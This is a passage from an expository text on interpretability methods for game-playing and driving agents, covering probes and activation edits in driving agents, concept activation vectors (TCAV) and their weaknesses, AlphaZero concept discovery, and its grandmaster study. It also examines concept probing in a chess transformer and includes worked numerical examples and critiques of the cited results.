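The mechanism also shows how a plan can resemble a human one without working the same way. A person might choose the shorter of two routes by comparing their lengths, but the path channels do not seem to record length. The agent tends to take the shorter route because the two ends of that route meet sooner, and the agent then suppresses the alternative. The researchers could exploit this to make the agent take the longer route.

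### Wrong forecasts and wrong plans in driving agents

In Sokoban, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, but a driver also has to anticipate what other people will do. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* whether driving agents forecast other vehicles' movements and use those forecasts to plan their own route.

Three kinds of model learned from scenes of recorded traffic. A behaviour-cloning agent learned to copy human driving from up to 80,000 scenes. A second agent learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, using up to 10,000 scenes and a billion steps of practice. It reached its destination in 98.9% of new scenes, compared with 58.7% for the cloning agent. The third model, SMART, learned by imitation to predict the movements of many vehicles at once. Only the second agent learned from reward, and even it practised on roads and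 starting positions taken from human traffic.

The researchers divided the area around the car into 64 cells and trained linear probes to predict which cell a vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. For the cloning agent, macro F1 was above 0.5 for the car's own future position but below 0.1 for other vehicles. For the reinforcement-learning agent, probing the network instead of the raw input improved the score for the car's own position by about 0.3. For other vehicles, the improvement was 0.06 at one second and zero at four. Before collisions, the probes' signal for the area around the car became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. The reinforcement-learning agent had few collisions to analyse, so this finding is less certain for that agent.

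In some scenes, the forecast for another vehicle and the plan for the agent's own car were both wrong. As with matched failures in Hex, an unusual scene could cause both errors. The probes might also be unreliable in such scenes, making both decoded paths look wrong even if the network's information is correct. An intervention avoids these problems by keeping the scene fixed and changing only the activations.

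Jeon and colleagues therefore adapted the Sokoban method. They added a probe's vector to the activations for another vehicle so that the vehicle's decoded path crossed the agent's or a wrong forecast became correct. They then used another probe on a later layer to check whether the agent's plan had changed as it should. It had in 37 of 58 cases for the reinforcement-learning agent, 36 of 59 for the cloning agent and 40 of 64 for SMART. All five attempts to correct the reinforcement-learning agent's mistaken forecasts improved its decoded plan, but five cases are very few.

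These results are better evidence than matched errors that forecasts influence plans, but weaker evidence than the Sokoban results. The researchers compared the edits with random labels in only a handful of examples. With random labels, the plan stayed the same in some examples and became a zigzag in one. In much of the Sokoban experiment, the success rate for random edits reached about 30%. Without a corresponding rate here, we can't tell how much of the effect depends on the content of the forecast.

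They also measured the change with a probe instead of letting the car drive on, so the edit might have altered activations that the probe uses but that don't affect the steering. Removing all other vehicles from the simulation made the agents' cars leave the road more often, although the task should have become easier. Other vehicles do influence these agents, though not always through a sensible forecast of where those vehicles will go. To show that better forecasts make the agents safer, researchers would need to apply the edits during a drive and count the collisions.

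## Concept activation vectors: measuring whether a concept sways a decision

The Sokoban researchers added a concept's vector to the agent's activations and watched what the agent did. An approach that takes less computation is to calculate how much an output would change if the activations moved a tiny distance in the concept's direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced this method for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) and called it testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV.

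### From pictures of stripes to a score

Suppose a network labels photographs, and a researcher wants to know whether stripes count towards the label "zebra". The network has no label for "striped", so the researcher defines the concept through examples:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
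3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector, *v*.
5. For each zebra photograph, calculate whether a tiny step along *v* would raise or lower the "zebra" output.
6. Count the share of zebra photographs for which it would rise.
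7. Repeat everything with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and check whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

The first three steps amount to fitting a linear probe. The fifth brings in the rest of the network. Let *a* be the activations for a photograph *x*, and let *h*(*a*) be the "zebra" output that the later layers compute from them. Kim and colleagues use the logit, which is the output before the network converts it to a probability. The sensitivity of the output to the concept is a directional derivative:

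*S*(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) [*h*(*a* + ε*v*) − *h*(*a*)] / ε = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

The gradient ∇*h*(*a*) lists how fast the output changes with each activation. The TCAV score is then:

TCAV = (number of zebra photographs with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

A score near 1 means a step towards "striped" nearly always favours "zebra", and a score near 0 means it hardly ever does. A score around 0.5 means the concept has no consistent influence.

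The repetition matters because any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, dots at first seemed important for recognising zebras, but the scores varied too much between runs to pass the test. Wherever the vectors passed, stripes came out as the most important texture. A concept can pass even if its influence is small. If the scores from 500 runs had a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of only 0.52 would pass easily.

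### Checking the method against a known answer

Many of the results were expected, such as the importance of red for fire engines and of Siberian huskies for dogsleds. With only 30 pictures per concept, Kim and colleagues also found that arms mattered for dumbbells, which fits earlier evidence that a network's representation of a dumbbell included the arm lifting it. The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", a less welcome finding.

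Plausible results could still be wrong, so Kim and colleagues built a test in which they could find out what the networks relied on. They wrote a caption on each picture of a zebra, cab or cucumber, then trained four networks, each on a set with a different proportion of wrong captions. A network could learn to recognise a cab by its appearance, by the word "cab" or by both. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that had relied on the words would do badly.

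All four networks recognised cabs mainly by appearance, and the TCAV scores reflected this. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on appearance as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for appearance rose too. Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output. The participants identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

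This is good evidence that TCAV can detect what a network uses. It is a favourable case, though, because the researchers could vary the captions independently of the pictures. Concepts in a game or on a road are seldom as easy to separate.

### The same calculation for a driving agent

For an agent, a set of states replaces the zebra photographs, and one of the agent's outputs replaces the "zebra" output. A hypothetical driving agent has a layer with two activations. A researcher collects images with and without a pedestrian ahead, fits the classifier and obtains *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The table gives the gradients of the "brake" logit and of the value estimate in five states, with the resulting sensitivities. In state 1, for example, the sensitivity of the "brake" logit is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0.

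| State | Gradient of "brake" | Sensitivity of "brake" | Gradient of value | Sensitivity of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | (−2, −1) | −2.0 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | (−1, 0) | −0.6 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | (−0.5, −1) | −1.1 |
| 5 | (1, −2) | −1.0 | (0, 0.5) | 0.4 |

Four of the five sensitivities for "brake" are positive, so its TCAV score is 4/5 = 0.8. The score for the value estimate is 1/5 = 0.2. A small step towards "pedestrian ahead" usually makes this agent more inclined to brake and lowers its value estimate, as we would hope. A real test would need many more states and a comparison with vectors fitted to random images.

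A probe could detect pedestrians just as well even if neither output depended on them. For example, in the two-unit agent that brakes only for the car in front, the pedestrian direction is perpendicular to the gradient of the braking output, so the sensitivity is exactly 0. TCAV can therefore identify a concept that a probe can decode but the agent doesn't use.

In this case, the score would be 0 because zero is not positive, the same score as for a concept that always discourages braking. In practice, the estimated vector would be slightly off. Because the gradient is the same in every state, the score would then be either 0 or 1, depending on the direction of the error. If errors in both directions were equally common, the scores would average about 0.5 over many runs, and the significance test would correctly show no influence.

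Counting signs also discards the size of the effect. States 1 and 2 count equally in the table, although braking is ten times as sensitive in state 1. If the sensitivity in state 5 were −10 instead of −1, the score would still be 0.8, but the average sensitivity would fall from 0.42 to −1.38. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a different measure could include the size. *CEBaB* (2022), a study of how concepts affect language models, uses the directional derivative itself to preserve the size.

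A derivative also describes only tiny changes. Suppose the braking output is max(0, *z* − 1), and *z* rises from 0.5 to 2 when a pedestrian appears. The output is flat at *z* = 0.5, so the sensitivity there is zero, yet the pedestrian raises the output from 0 to 1. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) proposes moving the activations a larger distance along the concept vector and recomputing the output. That would catch such cases, but like steering, it could push the activations outside their normal range.

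Finally, the calculation covers a single decision and leaves out how that decision changes the situations the agent meets next. The value output does concern the future, but it is the agent's estimate and may be wrong.

### When the vector does not match its label

A TCAV score is only as reliable as the concept vector used to compute it. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) examined these vectors in networks trained on ordinary photographs and on Elements, a collection of artificial images in which they controlled each object's colour, shape, texture and position.

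Nicolson and colleagues found that the same concept can get contradictory scores at different layers. In one Elements network, the concept "cross" seemed to count towards the class "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at the next, even though linear classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer tested. They proved that vectors at two layers can have exactly the same effect only if the computation between the layers is a linear function plus a repeating function whose period matches the first vector. Real networks are unlikely to meet that condition.

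To measure how often results differed between layers, they gave each pair of concept and class a consistency score, which is 1 if the results for every layer are on the same side of the random baseline and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for photographs. But 23% of the Elements scores and 14% of those for photographs were 0.5 or lower, so in those cases at least a quarter of the layers had results on the opposite side of the baseline from the rest. A researcher who tests an agent at only one layer could easily pick an unrepresentative layer.

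A vector can also be entangled, meaning that it represents another concept as well as the intended one. In one version of Elements, only triangles could be red. A network trained on these images gave red a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although the class did not depend on colour. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so it probably was not relying on red. It might have given colour a little weight, but the vectors for red and triangle had also become more similar, which could produce the high score even if the network ignored colour. When every combination of colour and shape was equally common, only stripes and triangles scored highly across several layers.

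The two-unit driving agent shows how badly this can mislead. On the road where the car in front brakes exactly when a pedestrian is ahead, the fitted classifier gives the vector (1, 0), so the sensitivity of braking is ½ in every state and the TCAV score is 1. New random images from the same road give the same score, so this false result passes the significance test.

Nicolson and colleagues also showed that a vector can depend on where the concept appears. They tested a network that had learned the class "striped triangles on the left". A vector fitted to stripes on the left had a high score, while the score for stripes on the right was often no different from random. This helps researchers find out whether position affects a network's decisions, but it can mislead a researcher whose example pedestrians all happen to be on the right-hand pavement.

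Nicolson and colleagues list the AlphaZero chess study among papers that could have benefited from checking for entanglement and position dependence. In archived games most kings castle on the same side, so a vector for "king under attack" might represent only attacks on that corner of the board. They recommend testing several layers, comparing the vectors of related concepts and mapping which parts of the input contribute most to a vector.

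Even when nothing else correlates with the concept, the classifier's vector may point the wrong way. Suppose *c* is 1 when a pedestrian is ahead and 0 otherwise, *n* is unrelated variation such as the brightness of the scene, and the two activations are:

*u*₁ = *c* + *n*

*u*₂ = *n*

The best way to separate the examples is to subtract *u*₂ from *u*₁, which cancels *n* and gives the classifier's vector, (1, −1)/√2. But a pedestrian changes only *u*₁, so the activations move along (1, 0). If the braking output is *u*₁ + 2*u*₂, a pedestrian raises it by 1, but the output's sensitivity along the classifier's vector is (1 − 2)/√2 ≈ −0.71. The TCAV score would be 0 when it should be 1.

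*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that this problem occurs in practice. Its test used artificial birds that a network could identify only from particular concepts, so the scores for those concepts should have differed from 0.5. But vectors from the most widely used type of classifier could produce arbitrary scores. The paper recommends pattern-based vectors, which in their simplest form are the average activations with the concept minus the average without it. In the example, *n* averages out, leaving the correct result, (1, 0). Averaging doesn't solve entanglement. On the road where the car in front always brakes for pedestrians, averaging gives the same misleading direction as the classifier.

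### Scores that do not settle

Two researchers can get different scores from the same network and the same pictures of stripes if they draw different random pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that one run might give a score of 0.7 and another 0.5. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. Their experiments on images, tables, text and combined image-and-text models were consistent with this result.

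The TCAV score often failed to settle in the same way. Its variance fell at first and then levelled off, however many random examples Wenkmann and Garreau added. They attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero. In the driving example, turning the vector by about 16 degrees, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), changes the sensitivity of braking in state 4 from 0.2 to −0.2, which lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.6. More examples would make such a large turn less likely, but if the true sensitivity is exactly zero, even the smallest error determines its sign.

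Their advice for getting a stable score is to divide the random examples into several sets, calculate a score with each and take the average. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, argue against dividing them. They would fit one vector to all the examples and replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

α-TCAV = average of Φ(α*S*(*x*))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. A strongly positive sensitivity still counts as almost 1 and a strongly negative one as almost 0, but a sensitivity near zero counts as about ½. As α grows, the transition becomes sharper and the formula approaches the original TCAV score.

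Schnoor and colleagues recommend setting α to 1/τ for each input, where τ is the standard deviation of that input's sensitivity across different choices of examples. If the errors are normally distributed and neither sign is more likely beforehand, each term is then the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. For the driving agent, suppose that each component of *v* has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The five terms for "brake" are then 1.00, 0.81, 1.00, 0.76 and 0.01. Their average is 0.72 instead of 0.8 because the two doubtful states, at 0.81 and 0.76, contribute less.

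A smaller α, equal to 1/(τ√(*s* − 1)), gives the same expected score as averaging over *s* separate sets. Schnoor and colleagues calculate that its variance is about a third lower. With five sets, the driving agent's score would be 0.68. On this analysis, Wenkmann and Garreau are right that averaging stabilises the score, but a researcher can get the same benefit from a single vector. The result assumes normally distributed errors and a good estimate of their size, which may be hard to obtain in a layer with thousands of activations.

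With α = 1/τ, α-TCAV does not remove all the sampling noise. If an input's true sensitivity is exactly zero, its term is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The term's variance is 1/12, compared with ¼ for the original count, and adding examples does not reduce it. Keeping α fixed as examples are added would make the term settle at ½, but it would no longer be a probability. Neither choice of α corrects a vector that represents the wrong concept, because α-TCAV addresses only sampling noise.

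### Testing policies

Researchers have seldom applied TCAV to reinforcement-learning policies. *State2Explanation* (2023) observes that most concept-based explanations are for classifiers and that the few for sequential decisions are limited in scope. One exception is *Human Decision-Making Concepts with Goal-Oriented Reasoning for Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which Lee, Sandoval and Cruz trained agents in a simulated movement-prediction environment to represent different human concepts and priorities. They then combined TCAV with reward decomposition, which separates the reward an agent expects into parts for different goals, and report that they could tell the agents' concepts apart. Because they had trained the concepts into the agents, this result tests the method, much as the caption experiment did, but doesn't show what agents learn from reward alone.

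The most developed adaptation comes from Sagar, Taparia and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making*. They studied robot controllers trained with labels, by copying demonstrations, or with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. A robot's commands are often continuous numbers, so there is no class such as "zebra" to test. The paper's method instead lets the researcher define an "action concept" by setting conditions on the output, such as a robot arm moving down and to the right with its gripper open.

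They also replace the single concept vector with a probability distribution over vectors, draw many vectors from it, and report the mean and standard deviation of the resulting scores. They advise ignoring the score if the classifier cannot separate the examples accurately. If the classifier is accurate but the scores vary widely, the explanation is one of several that fit.

An experiment by Sagar and colleagues with JetBot, a small wheeled robot, shows why concept scores are useful. They trained its network on 175 images labelled "obstacle" and 175 labelled "free", intending it to avoid an orange box. When they described the training to 20 engineering students, many guessed that the network had learned to detect orange. The concept scores suggested that it relied on darkness instead. The researchers then varied the brightness of the box and found that the network's confidence changed with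 it. This direct check makes the result convincing, but the network learned from labelled images, so the experiment doesn't show which concepts agents learn from reward.

One obstacle to similar studies of reinforcement-learning agents is a shortage of labelled examples. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that methods such as TCAV usually need a ready-made list of concepts or a labelled dataset. Photographs of stripes are easy to find, but there are few collections of game states labelled "about to be trapped". *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes defining concepts over states as a key challenge, and addresses it by writing them as yes/no functions, as the chess researchers did.

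An agent's states are also strongly correlated. A thousand consecutive camera images may show the same pedestrian on the same street, so they contain far less information than a thousand separate photographs. The 1/*N* rule and the formulas for α-TCAV assume independent examples, and applying them to consecutive images would make the scores look much more certain than they are. Drawing one image from each of many drives would help, but it would not remove entanglement, because pedestrians would still tend to appear where cars are slowing down.

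The states an agent encounters also change as it learns. An agent early in training often gets close to a pedestrian at full speed, while a skilled agent slows down early and almost never does. If a researcher tests each agent on its own drives, their TCAV scores may differ only because the states differ. Using one fixed set of states for both, as the AlphaZero study did with human games, makes the comparison fair, but some of those states will be unfamiliar to one of the agents.

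Then there is the choice of output. Suppose a step towards "pedestrian ahead" raises the logit for braking at a rate of 1 and the logit for accelerating at a rate of 3, and leaves steering unchanged. If the current probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the probability of braking changes at this rate:

0.5 × [1 − (0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 0)] = −0.35

The braking logit rises, but the agent becomes less likely to brake. This state would count as positive in a TCAV score for the logit but not in one for the probability of braking. When an agent chooses among several actions, the probability is usually the better output to test because it determines what the agent does.

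When an agent searches before it acts, the gradient of a network output leaves out the search's effect on the decision, as Schut and colleagues stress for AlphaZero. AlphaZero's search selects moves by how often it has tried them, and those counts change in whole steps, so they have no useful derivative. To find out whether a concept sways the final move, a researcher would have to shift the activations in every position the search evaluates, run the search again and see whether AlphaZero plays a different move.

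## Concepts nobody had labelled: AlphaZero and the grandmasters

Probes and concept activation vectors can find only concepts that researchers have chosen and collected examples of. If an agent plays well because of a pattern that has no name in any chess book, researchers who test for concepts such as check and king safety will miss it or mistake it for a familiar concept that overlaps with it.

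The results also depend on which examples are used. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined one scene-recognition network using two collections of labelled photographs. They fitted a vector for each of 32 concepts from each collection, then compared the two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was 0.078, although both sets of vectors detected their concepts reasonably well. They also used a simpler method, which predicted the network's answers from the labelled concepts. The network appeared to recognise hockey arenas by grandstands, goals and ice rinks when they used one collection, and by playthings and roads when they used the other.

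Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections' contents differed too much. Dogs, for example, appeared in 12% of the pictures in one and 0.5% in the other. A chess researcher could have the same problem after taking examples of "attack on the king" from grandmaster games in one study and from self-play in another. A longer list of concepts is not an easy solution. When Ramaswamy and colleagues showed people explanations built from 8 concepts, the participants recognised 72% of the concepts in each image, compared with 57% when the explanations used 32 concepts.

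### Starting from AlphaZero's choices

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero without labelling any positions. They released a preprint in October 2023 and published a revised article, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in March 2025.

The researchers began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on Elo, the usual chess rating scale, so its expected score against the weaker one was about 61%. AlphaZero presumably acquired the knowledge behind these different choices late in training, so that knowledge is unlikely to be elementary.

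For each position, Schut and colleagues took the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose and compared it with lines that the search had considered and rated lower. They assumed that AlphaZero had a reason for its choice, and that this reason corresponds to a direction in the activations. If *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations at step *t* of the chosen and rejected lines, they looked for the vector *v* that makes

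|*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|

as small as possible while satisfying

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*.

A vector of zeros would meet this condition, so in practice the condition also needs a minimum gap between the two sides. Suppose the gap is 1 and the layer has two activations. The chosen line produces (3, 1) and then (4, 1), while the rejected line produces (1, 1) and then (2, 3). The smallest vector that works is (0.5, 0), which gives a gap of exactly 1 at both steps. It gives the second activation no weight, even though the two lines differ there at the second step. Minimising the total size of the weights tends to set any that the comparison doesn't need to zero, as the L1 penalty did for the chess probes.

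A plan can also work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, which reverses the inequality. The researchers skipped pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branched off from later points in the chosen line, to narrow down the possible vectors.

Even so, a layer with 16,384 activations has so many dimensions that some vector will nearly always satisfy a few dozen of these conditions, so finding one is not evidence of a concept. Schut and colleagues expected many of their vectors to represent familiar ideas or to apply to only one position.

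### Checking the method on known concepts

To validate the approach, the researchers first applied it to concepts people had already labelled, including types of piece, Stockfish's scores, openings, and themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 chess positions sorted by strategic idea. According to the published article, the method found high-quality vectors from relatively few examples.

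The preprint adds an amplification test on strategic puzzles. While AlphaZero works on a puzzle whose solution depends on a known idea, such as placing a knight on a secure advanced square, the researchers strengthen the vector for that idea in its activations and check whether it plays better. Like the Sokoban interventions, this measures an effect on behaviour, and it has the same weaknesses as other forms of steering. It also requires puzzles with agreed themes and answers, and no such collection exists for a concept nobody has named. The test therefore supports the general method more than any particular discovery.

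### Teaching a weaker network

For the unlabelled vectors, Schut and colleagues required that a concept be teachable. For each vector, they searched for other positions in which AlphaZero's chosen line satisfied the same inequalities, and called these the concept's prototypes. They randomly split the prototypes into training and test sets.

The student was an earlier copy of AlphaZero's network that could play chess but seemed to lack the concept. It was the latest copy whose preferred move matched the final network's in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers trained the student to match the teacher's move probabilities on the training prototypes, then measured how often the two networks agreed on the test prototypes.

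A student might improve simply by copying a stronger player, so the same student was also trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It improved much less on the concept's test positions than it did when trained on prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student matched copies of AlphaZero that had trained by self-play for between 10,000 and 250,000 steps.

When tested on random positions, the students trained on prototypes also improved more than the students trained on random positions. This suggests that prototypes are better teaching material in general, perhaps because they contain more difficult decisions. Part of the advantage on the concept's own test positions may have the same cause. A stricter control would use equally difficult positions selected with a meaningless vector. Schut and colleagues say that a random vector would bring no improvement,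 but the learning curves they show compare prototypes only with random positions.

This stage, including the 20% rule for choosing a student, eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Of every 1,000 vectors, about 24 remained.

### What counts as new

Schut and colleagues then tried to remove concepts that were already present in human chess. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and extracted a set of principal directions from each group's activations. For a concept vector *v*, they calculated:

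novelty = (error when rebuilding *v* from *k* human-game directions) − (error when rebuilding *v* from *k* AlphaZero-game directions)

Each error is the squared length of the part of *v* that the directions cannot reproduce. Suppose *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the only human-game direction is (1, 0) and the only AlphaZero-game direction is (0, 1). The human direction leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64 and the AlphaZero direction leaves 0.6² = 0.36, so the novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. A concept passed if its score was positive for every value of *k* the researchers tried. This test removed another 27.1% of the concepts, leaving 17 or 18 of the original 1,000.

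The researchers chose which layers to search by comparing the ranks of sets of activation vectors. The rank of a set is the number of independent directions its vectors span. For example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the other two. The researchers used 17,184 positions from each source, enough that the number of positions did not limit the rank.

| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
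|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters' games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |
| Highest possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 412 more directions than the human games, a difference of about 5%. Schut and colleagues treat the number of directions, or rank, informally as a proxy for the number of concepts. The proxy is loose because one concept can occupy several directions, and several concepts can be combinations of the same few directions. Rank also counts every direction equally, whether the activations vary enormously along it or hardly at all.

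The difference might also come from unusual arrangements of pieces rather than new knowledge. Schut and colleagues point out that the input rank was slightly lower for AlphaZero's games, so greater variety in the input does not seem to explain the result. But input rank can miss variety in how features combine. Suppose one set of positions contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another also contains (1, 1), so both have rank 2. If the network adds a unit that switches on only when both inputs are 1, the first set still has rank 2, but the second now has rank 3. The same network produces a higher rank for the second set because that set includes a combination the first lacks, not because the network has learned anything new.

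The novelty score has a related problem: it compares two collections of games rather than what AlphaZero and grandmasters know, since both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's network. A player may understand an idea that rarely appears in human games because opponents avoid it. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which makes them easier to reproduce using directions from those games. Applying the same discovery method to human games would show how often the filter passes vectors that are not new.

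Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a complex new concept will usually be related to known ones, and that any verbal description will make it sound familiar. They didn't need labels to find the concept vectors, but to explain one of them in words they linked it to the vectors of labelled human concepts, and found connections with gaining space and with recapturing pieces.

### Four grandmasters

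They next tested whether people could learn the concepts. Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the online chess site, names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have held world championship titles of some kind. Each received three or four concepts, different from those given to the others, and went through three phases:

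1. The grandmaster solved four puzzles for each concept.
2. The grandmaster studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. The grandmaster solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The preprint gives the results as percentages, and the published article gives the underlying counts:

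| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, or 7 of 16. The published table lists only 15 puzzles but still reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which matches a total of 16. Either way, this player solved one more puzzle than before. Together, the four grandmasters improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

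Performance rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error is hard to reconcile with the counts. If each concept is one observation, the smallest standard error that whole-number changes could produce, given these counts and this average, is about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. Chance alone would still be an unlikely explanation, but the evidence for a gain is much weaker than it would be with the published standard error.

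The grandmasters needed different puzzles after study because they had seen the answers to the first set. The researchers allocated puzzles to the two phases at random, so neither phase was harder by design. But with four puzzles per concept in each phase, one or two unusually difficult positions could change the result considerably. The players also studied different concepts, so the researchers couldn't compare how two people did on the same puzzles.

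The article describes no control group. The players may have improved because seeing AlphaZero's answers encouraged them to look for strange moves of any kind. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely for elite players, who already look for non-obvious moves. They could have tested it without recruiting more grandmasters by including puzzles from a concept that the player had not studied. A similar improvement on those puzzles would suggest a general change in approach. The experiment with student networks included a comparison of this kind, using random positions.

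Even a gain specific to one concept might not mean that the grandmaster had learned a new idea. In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose the natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. Several moves later, White can give up a queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a poor exchange. White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

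Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea in chess. The blogger on Lichess argues that the grandmasters may have known the concepts but missed a critical move deep in the analysis, because AlphaZero calculates better than they do. But studying a few examples should not make a grandmaster calculate much more deeply. If the improvement is real, the players probably learned something about which moves to consider. They could have learned a specific concept, or just become more willing to consider giving up material.

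One grandmaster who studied the concept behind this puzzle improved from 0 of 4 correct to 2 of 4. Several players described AlphaZero's ideas as new or unnatural. Their comments are better evidence that the moves surprised experts than that the puzzles for each concept shared a single idea. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be immediately clear what their two published examples of this concept have in common.

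The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept, and the abstract on Oxford's website describes it as a preliminary human study. Outsiders cannot fully check it, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary and the players' individual answers are private. But the prototype puzzles given to the grandmasters are public, so another group could test new players on them with a proper control.

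### Human concepts in a chess transformer

If a network's most useful knowledge lies outside human vocabulary, tests for human concepts might work less well in the layers closest to its decisions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, by Lomasov and colleagues, reports this pattern in a transformer with 270 million parameters. They tested for six concepts from the Strategic Test Suite, including knight outposts, control of the centre and open files. Using a version of Schut and colleagues' method, they found sparse vectors that reached about 80–85% accuracy for well-defined concepts in layers 2 to 5. By layer 15, accuracy was typically 50–65%.

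In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained the network by supervised learning, with no reward, on positions from 10 million Lichess games. The chess engine Stockfish 16 estimated the chance of winning for every legal move, and the transformer learned to predict those estimates from 15.3 billion examples. Stockfish 16 was also a source of human influence, since its evaluation network had learned from an earlier version of the engine that used human rules of thumb.

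The high early scores are weak evidence that the network had learned these concepts. The transformer's input includes the move it is evaluating, and two of the six concepts are pawn advances on one side of the board, so a probe could get much of the answer from the move itself. Lomasov and colleagues report no comparison with the raw input or an untrained network, the controls that made the AlphaZero results informative. Without them, we can't tell how much of the 85% reflects what the network had learned.

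They describe the deep layers as drifting towards "alien" representations. A fall in a probe's accuracy has other possible explanations, as with the later layers of AlphaZero. The pattern is also not universal, because Schut and colleagues, in their preprint, could still separate human strategic concepts in AlphaZero's late layers using themes from the same test suite.

### Shuffling the starting position

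Lomasov and colleagues also tested whether the concepts carried over to Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. The rules and most strategic principles stay the same, but memorised openings become useless. Experts rated above 2200 Elo labelled 240 positions from high-level Chess960 games, 40 for each concept. The table gives the accuracy of three kinds of probe, averaged over the six concepts.

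| Probe | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on both | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse vector | 82.1% | 73.9% | 82.8% | 72.0% |
| Logistic regression | 76.5% | 69.3% | 75.4% | 65.3% |
| Small neural network | 62.5% | 55.1% | 64.1% | 59.5% |

Lomasov and colleagues report a drop of 10–20% from standard chess to Chess960. Their detailed results show smaller falls, between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points for individual concepts and probes, with an average of 7.6. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding.

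That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A probe trained on standard chess may have learned features that accompany knight outposts in ordinary games but not in Chess960, so it could fail more often on Chess960 even if the network represented outposts equally well in both. Training new probes on Chess960 positions would normally help to settle this, and the scores stayed low when the researchers did so. But those probes had fewer than 200 training positions for layers with 1,024 activations per token. Data seem to have been scarce even for standard chess. The small neural network could use information from every token and compute more than the linear probes, yet it scored about 20 points below the sparse vectors, most likely because it overfitted.

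The small test set also makes the results for any single concept uncertain. If the researchers tested a concept on 40 positions that contained it and 40 that did not, an accuracy of 74% would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Still, the falls are consistent enough across concepts to suggest a real average effect.

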